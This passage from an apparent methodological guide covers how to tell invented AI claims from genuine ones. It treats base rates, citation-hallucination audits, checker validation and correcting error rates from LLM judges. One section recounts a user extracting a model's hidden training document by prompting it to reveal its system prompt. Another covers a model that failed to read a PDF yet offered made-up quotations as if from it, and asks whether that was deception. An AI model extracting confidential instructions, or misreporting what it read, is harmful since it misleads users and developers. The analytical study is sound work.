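If a model makes 1,000 claims, with hypothetical values of $q = 0.10$, $f = 0.02$, $c = 0.95$ and $r = 0.90$, it invents 100 of them, and 98 of those have no match. Of the 900 genuine claims, 855 have their basis in the record, and the search finds about 770 of them, so about 130 genuine claims have no match either. Only 98 of the roughly 228 unmatched claims, or 43%, are therefore inventions. A reviewer who called all the unmatched claims fabricated would be wrong about most of them, even though the record is 95% complete and the search finds 90% of what is there.

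The next table keeps $q$ at 0.10 and $f$ at 0.02 and changes the other two. These inputs are illustrative too.

| Situation | $c$ | $r$ | Chance that an unmatched claim is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some material missing, ordinary search | 0.95 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Complete record, ordinary search | 1 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Some material missing, thorough search | 0.95 | 0.99 | 65% |
| Complete record, thorough search | 1 | 0.99 | 92% |
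| General knowledge, thorough search | 0.05 | 0.99 | 10% |

Improving only the record or only the search leaves a lot of doubt. The doubt depends on $1-cr$, the share of genuine claims for which the search finds no match. This share is 14.5% in the first row, 10% in the second, 6% in the third and 1% in the fourth.

The alternative explanations all involve a lower $c$ or $r$. Lost messages, unseen input and knowledge from training lower $c$, the chance that the basis for the claim is in the record. A search for the wrong words, or a checker that can't recognise a fair inference, lowers $r$, the chance of finding it.

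The prior chance of invention matters just as much. In *The Personalization Mirage*, where models described users from three facts, at least 24% of each model's claims were unsupported. With $q = 0.24$, the figure in the first row of the table rises from 43% to 68%. By contrast, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit of biomedical papers that verified about 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. If a search missed 1% of the genuine references, it would miss about 240 of them for every fabricated one. In addition to looking references up, the audit compared the details of each one, searched for titles, filtered out false alarms and checked results by hand.

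A reviewer also has to be careful when several claims are absent, because the absences may have a single cause. Suppose the letter gives both the daughter's name and her school, and the model either invented both details or neither. If the two absences were independent, they would raise the 43% in the first row to 84%. But both details could have come from one lost session. If the missing 5% of the material always contains either both details or neither, the figure is only 64%.

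### References that no database contains

Researchers can test this reasoning on published references, because each one implies that a certain work exists, and they can search publication databases for it. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, studied reference lists from papers on computing education. They first tried to match each reference to the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of the field's research. They then took 904 unmatched references that appeared to cite a venue in the field and searched for the titles in a second database, Semantic Scholar. It returned a match for nearly three-quarters of them, leaving 239 unmatched.

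Denny and colleagues treated the remaining 239 only as candidates, since a database may not cover a work and software can misread a title. The record can also be wrong. They examined 828 other references whose listed authors didn't seem to match ACM's data. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the published PDF, and the mistake was in ACM's copy of it.

They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid publication and the reference contained information they could show was false. One reference cites an article starting on page 36 of a 2020 conference's proceedings, but no article starts on that page. This is much better evidence than an empty search result because the proceedings are a complete list, so $c$ is 1. By this standard, hallucinated references at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained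 at least one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of language-technology conferences, also checked every candidate by hand. If the researchers found a similar paper, they counted the reference as invented only when at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source.

Some works can't be looked up this way, so *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) gives its citation checker a category between real and fabricated. This category includes non-academic sources, which bibliographic databases often don't cover.

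Software that skips these precautions flags many valid references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested GPT-5.1 on a mixture of valid and faulty references. Without any database, it caught 83.7% of the faulty references but also flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. With up to five lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% but flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. If one reference in ten were faulty, about 18% of its flags would be right.

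A two-stage checker did far better. A rule-based program checked each reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checker caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones, so about 75% of its flags would be right at the same fault rate. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they treat its results as an upper bound.

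### Claims that refer to the record

Absence counts most against claims about the record itself, such as "you told me", "the report says" or "I ran". Anything Ruth told the model should be in her messages, and any command an agent ran should be in its log. Training can't supply the basis for such a claim, so $c$ depends only on how complete the record is.

When the record is complete, absence from it can show that a claim about what the user said is false. Suppose Ruth has a daughter but never mentioned her to the model. If the model says "You told me that you have a daughter," that claim is false. The claim "You have a daughter" would be true but unsupported by the record.

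Absence from the record is the weakest evidence of invention when a claim is general knowledge. A letter might include the sentence "Landlords in England must keep the heating in repair", which a model could easily have learned in training. Nobody would expect to find it in Ruth's messages. As the last row of the table shows, the chance that the model invented the sentence is 10% both before and after the search. A legal reference would be a better place to check it.

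The wording can move a claim from one group to the other. "Your agreement says that the landlord must keep the heating in repair" is a claim about the agreement, so it is wrong if the agreement has no such clause, even though the law imposes the duty. A checker should therefore judge the attribution and the content separately.

Private details with no stated source, such as "my daughter's asthma", fall in between. Their absence from the record is fairly strong evidence against them, but the model could still have reasonably inferred them or taken them from notes from another conversation.

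### The wrong book

Such notes seem to explain a case that looked like large-scale hallucination. In *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, Mark Carrigan describes asking GPT 5.2 about a draft of a book and repeatedly getting answers about a completely different one. He was baffled until he remembered discussing another book project with it a month earlier, in a separate conversation. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations that it treats as relevant, and he concluded that it had done so here.

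If he had compared the answers with only the current conversation, he would have found almost none of them there. The claims had a basis in material he wasn't looking at, so he would have overestimated $c$ in the formula.

His explanation is probably right. A model inventing a book would be unlikely to arrive at one he was actually writing, and an unfinished book is unlikely to be in the training data. But he doesn't report seeing a log of what the software retrieved. He could have tested the explanation by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off. If the other book appeared only when memory was on, the stored conversations would almost certainly be the cause.

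Carrigan also showed his post to GPT 5.2 and asked it to explain the error. It replied with a detailed account of how the retrieval system had given too much weight to past conversations. A model's explanation of its own output needs checking like its other claims, and this one adds little evidence because the post already contained Carrigan's diagnosis and nothing indicates that the model could inspect the retrieval process.

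A saved memory could show that a model didn't invent a claim, but the memory itself can be wrong. For example, ChatGPT had saved a memory that Carrigan has a son, which he says isn't true.

### A document that was in no prompt

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss tried to get Claude Opus 4.5 to reveal its system prompt in late 2025. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections of their prompts, but Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" that seemed unusually specific. He eventually obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values.

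The text wasn't in the system prompt, so anyone checking it against the source record would have found it absent, and the obvious explanation was that the model had made it up. Weiss's one reason to doubt this was that when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was a dropped parenthesis. A model usually varies a long text more than that when it is making it up.

The ten responses didn't settle the matter, because they all followed the same earlier conversation and a model can repeat a mistake consistently. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss also had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation either, since copies of one model have learned the same things, including the same errors.

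Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it. The training included supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. Willison had held off reporting the story until she confirmed it.

The model had therefore reproduced text from training. The document was never in the source record, so the text wasn't grounded, but it wasn't fabricated either. By presenting the text as part of its system prompt, the model also made a separate, false claim about the record.

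Askell also warned that such extractions aren't always completely accurate, though she described most as "pretty faithful". A reader therefore can't quote a sentence from Weiss's text as Anthropic's wording without checking it against the original. Anthropic published a fuller document in January 2026. The two employees who shared Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* on a forum noted that it contained almost all of the earlier content but was more than twice as long. Because Anthropic had revised the document, a difference between Weiss's text and the published version doesn't show that the extraction was wrong.

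### A correct quotation from an unread file

The opposite mistake is to find a quotation in the source and conclude that the model took it from there. One forum user gave ChatGPT a scanned article as a PDF, asked for quotations, and reported getting several that were made up. Another user tried the same file and got an eight-word line that does appear in the article. When he asked for a longer quotation, the model replied that it couldn't read the PDF.

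A text search would have marked the first answer as a verbatim match. At first, the second user assumed that the model had recalled the line from training. He then repeated the request with a setting that showed him the model's reasoning, and got the same line. This time he could see that the model had found it by searching the web for the article. When he asked for more, the model tried to extract text from the scan, failed, and searched the web again.

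The quotation from that second run was grounded in a web page, not the PDF. This matters to anyone checking whether the model read the file, because if it couldn't read the scan, one correct line is no reason to trust its summary of the rest.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the document also influenced the statement. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite any passage that supports it. They call this *post-rationalization*.

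They also describe testing for it by changing the relevant information in the source and seeing whether the answer changes. For Ruth, a reviewer could make a copy of her tenancy agreement that gives the landlord 10 days for repairs instead of 14, and ask for the letter again. If the new letter says 10 days, the model is using the clause. If it still says 14, the number probably came from somewhere else. The reviewer should repeat this a few times because answers vary. The test shows only how the model behaves now, so the first letter could still have been produced differently.

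Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a different test, which moves words but not facts. They gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five passages, and required a citation for every sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

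| Questions | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

These figures need no correction for citations that would have moved without the four added words. The input would then be identical to the original, and the researchers used a setting that makes the model give the same answer to the same input.

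In another version of the test, they added the words to passages the model had already cited for a different sentence, then counted how often it cited those passages anywhere in the new answer. The rate was 100% with no words added, because they had chosen the passages for having been cited, and fell to between 79% and 90% with the words added. Without that comparison, the second result would have been badly misleading, because it looks like a very high rate of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for passages of this kind, using a larger model, but their figure is hard to interpret because they made no such comparison.

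The meaning of the moved citations is less clear. Khan and Bhuyan treat them as a sign that the model attaches citations to matching words. But the added words contain the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage may only be following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and haven't checked by hand how often it applies. In either case, the citation shows a reader where to find the words, but learning where the answer came from requires testing the model.

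Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for right answers. None did detectably better than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study could probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but not a much smaller one. Khan and Bhuyan also supplied the passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

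### What neither result shows about intent

An invented quotation can look like a lie, especially if it is exactly what the user hoped to find. The user who received the made-up quotations argued that the model must have had some indication that it couldn't read the file, that it didn't mention this, and that what it wrote seemed designed to please him. Others replied that an invented quotation will look like the one somebody asked for, just as an invented weather report will look like a weather report, so ordinary error would also produce a good fit with the request.

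The reply is right that we should expect a made-up quotation to suit the request whether or not the model is trying to mislead anyone, so the fit doesn't show which is the case. The same is true of Ruth's daughter. Mentioning a sick child makes a complaint more persuasive, but letters of complaint often mention family hardship, and a model could reproduce that pattern without trying to deceive her landlord.

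The stronger part of the user's argument concerns what the model had received. Deceiving someone usually means stating something you believe to be false in order to make them believe it. A log can provide evidence that the model believed its statement was false. If the log shows a failed attempt to read the PDF, followed by an answer presented as a quotation from the PDF, then the model had information that the attempt failed and left it out. That is worse than an error made without any warning, but it doesn't show why the model left the information out, since models also overlook or misread material they were given.

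A match can't rule out deception either. The eight-word line was accurate, yet it gave the impression that the model had read the article.

Evidence about intent has to come from how the model behaves across many runs. For example, researchers could give it unreadable files and vary whether the context suggests that the user can check its quotations. If it invented quotations mainly when the context suggested that the user couldn't check them, simple error would be a poor explanation. A reviewer with one transcript can't make this comparison, and is better off writing "the answer presents a quotation from a file the model had failed to read" than "the model lied".

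## Measuring the checker and reporting a rate

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's assistant wants to know how often the assistant's letters contain unsupported claims. It takes 1,050 claims from a month's letters and sets aside 50 as undetermined, because they depend on attachments it didn't keep. A checker flags 65 of the other 1,000. The company can't yet report an error rate of 6.5%, because some of those flags are probably wrong and the checker has probably missed some unsupported claims.

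### Labelling a sample by hand

To measure how well the checker works, people have to label some of the claims, including some it didn't flag. Labelling only the flagged claims would show how many flags are right but not what the checker missed.

Suppose a checker flags 65 of 1,000 claims, and reviewers label all 65 plus a random fifth of the other 935, which is 187. They find that 44 of the flagged claims and two of the 187 unflagged ones are unsupported. Each of the 187 stands for five claims, so the checker probably missed about ten. Its estimated recall is then 44 out of 54, or 81%. Someone who forgot to multiply by five would get 44 out of 46, or 96%.

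The recall estimate also rests on only two misses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 94%. Labelling more unflagged claims would narrow it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns against taking error rates from whatever labelled examples are available, because a checker's mistakes may be concentrated in certain kinds of material. It recommends drawing the validation sample with the same random design and weights as the main sample.

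Two people should label each claim independently, without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the company should calculate their agreement before they discuss differences. Having a second person only review the first person's labels can catch slips, but it doesn't show how often two careful readers would disagree.

The labellers also need an "undetermined" option. If the company left out its 50 undetermined claims, it would report that 54 of the remaining 1,000, or 5.4%, are unsupported. The rate across all 1,050 claims could be from 5.1%, if the record would have supported all 50, to 9.9%, if it would have supported none.

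Agreement with the labels is not enough to show that a checker works. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS faithfulness, a widely used automatic score, on 20 responses that the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS matched 15 of the labels, but only because it flagged all 20 responses and 15 were faulty. It marked advice, sums worked out from the supplied figures, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Its recall and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound responses that it flagged) were both 100%.

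### Planting errors

Some errors are too rare for a random sample to contain many. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether an AI system has turned hearsay into fact when saving a memory. The paper concludes that nobody can measure how well the tool catches this error where it seldom happens. The alternative to random sampling is to plant errors and count how many the checker finds.

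1. Start with outputs that people have checked and found fully supported.
2. Choose errors of the kinds that matter. For Ruth's letters, these could include an invented daughter, "28 days" in place of "14 days", and a "not" inserted into a quotation.
3. Make one change at a time and record where it is. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in scientific peer reviews, first has a model decide whether a given error can go into a given sentence, then has a model insert it and leave the rest alone.
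4. Have people check the results, since an edit can accidentally produce another supported claim. For the test set of *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of financial conversations in Korean, annotators reviewed and revised every planted error. Two different models had written the errors, so that the test wouldn't depend on the habits of one.
5. Mix the altered outputs with untouched ones and run the checker. Count the catches separately for each kind of error, and count the flags on untouched outputs too.

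In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this sort on fourteen models. In one part, they planted errors in agents' logs, such as an unfounded premise or a misread tool result. The best accuracy was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 50%. A company that tests its checker this way should count "uncertain" answers separately, because the same combined score can come from caution or from a mixture of right and wrong answers.

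A checker's recall on planted errors may differ from its recall on real ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that planted errors reflect the procedure that made them, so results on them don't necessarily carry over to errors that models make on their own. Planted tests are best for finding kinds of error that a checker misses entirely and for noticing when an update has made the checker worse.

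FACTWASH ran its tool on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries, and the tool blocked 65% of the sentences that all three annotators had called clean. This run on real text exposed two defects that the paper's own test material had missed, and fixing them lowered the figure to 37.5%. Much of the remainder came from using the tool on material it was not suited to, since a news summary may reasonably leave out "according to the AP" but a stored memory must keep it.

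### The rate depends on the judge

In April 2026, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello reported in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* that between 3.7% and 18.7% of an AI search system's claims lacked support from the videos it cited. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 pairs of a claim and a YouTube video it cited. Using the same instructions, three LLM judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

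| Judge | Claims flagged, lowest to highest of the three subjects | Most common reason | Agreement with first and second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | Specific detail not in the source | 80.4%, 90.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | Specific detail not in the source | 90.2%, 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | Overstatement | 82.4%, 94.1% |

The published range reflects differences in both judge and question type, since the lowest figure is Grok's for medical questions and the highest is GPT-5.2's for general ones. On general questions alone, the judges flagged 6.5%, 6.0% and 18.7%, so the choice of judge could still triple the rate.

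Most of the gap comes from GPT-5.2's stricter standard for overstatement. The judges also disagreed about small changes in meaning. For example, a video on a genetic condition explained that nail changes become less *frequent* from the thumb to the little finger, but the search system claimed that they become less *severe*. Grok accepted the claim, and the other two judges flagged it.

All three judges gave the same answer, supported or unsupported, on 87.7% of the claims. Because most claims were supported, three judges flagging claims at random at the same rates would still have agreed on roughly three-quarters of them.

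Two people then labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. Each went on to label a separate sample, one of 102 claims (including the original 49) and the other of 101. Each sample contained about equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, so the agreement rates in the table don't apply to the whole collection, where it accepted about 95% of claims.

In the second annotator's sample, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims the annotator found unsupported. But the sample included only 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. Even if those were drawn at random, finding no misses among them is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, the roughly 11,400 accepted claims would include nearly 700 misses, more than the roughly 560 claims that Gemini 3 Flash flagged in total.

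The judges also couldn't see the videos, so they lacked part of the record. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the video for 997 claims, about half of which had counted as unsupported. It accepted 62.6% of the 997, a net increase of about 125 claims. Some claims had therefore been flagged because the evidence for them was on the screen but not in the transcript.

They also looked for features that predicted a flag. The strongest predictors were a claim's similarity in meaning to the transcript and the share of its nouns that appeared in the video's text. Other things being equal, a claim with all its nouns in that text had odds of a flag between 5 and 21 times lower, depending on the judge and subject, than a claim with none. Each additional word in a claim raised the odds by about 3% to 9%. Similarity to the video's title made little consistent difference.

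These features explain only a small part of the variation, and they predict the judges' verdicts, which may not match the truth. A judge may find close paraphrases easier to confirm. The features can still help a reviewer decide which claims to read first.

Adding more judges doesn't show which one is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges assessed answers from an AI dental-hygiene coach. On the same 200 answers, one judge flagged 3.5% for hallucination and another flagged 21.5%. Without expert labels, the researchers couldn't tell whether the stricter judge was finding real errors or raising false alarms.

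Changing the judge can also erase a measured difference between two models. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the first judge found a small difference in how often two models added unsupported claims. A stronger judge from the same family found many more additions by both models and no detectable difference between them.

### Share of claims or share of reports

A rate also depends on whether the researchers counted whole reports or individual claims. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of coding agents' reports, but about 20.5% of the individual claims used to test their checker, FaithDetector, were unfaithful.

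If a share $\theta$ of claims is bad and each report has $k$ claims, the share of reports with at least one bad claim would be

$$1 - (1-\theta)^k$$

provided that bad claims occurred independently. With 5% bad claims, this gives 26% of reports with six claims and 64% of reports with 20. An agent that writes longer reports can therefore look worse by this measure without being any less accurate.

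Bad claims tend to occur together. The detector's test reports had about six claims each, so if errors were independent, a 20.5% error rate per claim would have put at least one error in roughly three-quarters of the reports. Yang and colleagues found half that share. Reliably converting between per-claim and per-report rates requires knowing how the errors cluster.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. FaithDetector wrongly flags 2.24% of faithful claims. If these mistakes were independent, a report with 20 claims, all faithful, would have a 36% chance of at least one flag. A company that wants to know how many reports are faulty therefore has to measure the checker's error rates on whole reports.

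### When errors are rarer

FaithDetector's precision of 90.93% depends on how common unfaithful claims are. In the table, only the share of unfaithful claims changes, while the detector's recall (86.98%) and false-alarm rate (2.24%) are assumed to stay the same.

| Claims that are unfaithful | Unfaithful claims caught, per 1,000 claims | Faithful claims flagged, per 1,000 claims | Flag rate | Flags that are right |
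|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (the study) | 179 | 18 | 19.7% | 91% |
| 5% | 43 | 21 | 6.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 22 | 3.1% | 28% |

When 5% of claims are unfaithful, a third of the flags are wrong, although the checker is no worse than before, and the flag rate is higher than the true rate. When 20.5% are unfaithful, the flag rate is slightly too low because the claims that FaithDetector misses outnumber its false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 15% of claims are unfaithful.

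### Correcting the rate

If both error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate from the flag rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For the middle row of the table, this is (6.48 − 2.24)/(86.98 − 2.24), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges and show how to attach a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments, the standard error is

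$$\frac{1}{R-F}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{R(1-R)}{m_1}}$$

Here $p$ is the flag rate among $n$ new claims and $\theta$ is the corrected rate. The false-alarm rate $F$ comes from $m_0$ faithful claims with human labels, and the recall $R$ from $m_1$ unfaithful ones.

FaithDetector's error rates come from tests on 1,872 faithful and 484 unfaithful claims. If it flagged 6.5% of 1,000 new claims, the 95% interval for the true rate of unfaithful claims would run from about 3% to 7%. If the same error rates had come from only 100 faithful and 25 unfaithful claims, the interval would run from zero to about 9%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so when unfaithful claims are rare, it makes sense to devote much of the labelling effort to faithful ones.

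These intervals are somewhat too narrow because the formula treats claims as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction in a study of peer reviews and resampled whole papers to address this problem. A company could do the same by resampling whole letters.

The correction assumes that both error rates are the same on the new material. Suppose 5% of claims in a new set of reports are unfaithful, but FaithDetector's false-alarm rate there is 5% instead of 2.24%. It would flag 9.1% of the claims, and correcting with the old rates would give 8.1%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of bad answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. But judges may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

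*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's verdicts made a wrong ranking worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

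The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its recall minus its false-alarm rate, which is the denominator of the formula, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the other figures. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to use. Fiedler recommends publishing the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate for every model in a comparison, and making weaker claims when it is small or varies between models.

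The correction is also of little use for very rare errors. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to find harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, warns that a corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a real case. Almost any false-alarm rate would then produce more false cases than real ones. The study applied the correction only to reports selected by an earlier stage, 78% of which were real cases.

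A flag rate of zero can't be corrected either if the checker catches nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a coffee brand's ordering assistant whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch. People reviewing the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula gives zero divided by zero here, because there were no flags, no catches and no false alarms.

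The language model that judged the conversations was only part of the problem. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so those notes had no effect. A validation should therefore test the result people act on, not just the judge's verdicts, which may not affect that result.

### What to state with a rate

Readers can't interpret a rate without knowing how it was obtained. Fiedler also asks anyone reporting a rate to state whether it is corrected and which sources of uncertainty its interval includes. The company's report on its letters could contain the following.

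| State | Example |
|---|---|
| The record | Sign-up forms, messages and the prompts as sent, for letters written in March |
| Its gaps | No text for some attachments |
| The unit | Single claims, 1,050 in total |
| The judge | The model's name and version, with its full instructions |
| Strictness | Changing "may" to "will" counts as unsupported, and a one-step inference counts as supported |
| Error rates | Recall 81% (95% interval 55% to 94%) and false alarms 2.2%, from 252 claims labelled by two people, with their kappa |
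| Undetermined share | 50 of 1,050 claims (4.8%), left out of the rate |
| The result | 6.5% of the remaining claims flagged, and an estimated 5.4% unsupported after hand-labelling (95% interval 4.7% to 8.0%, for uncertainty about missed claims only) |
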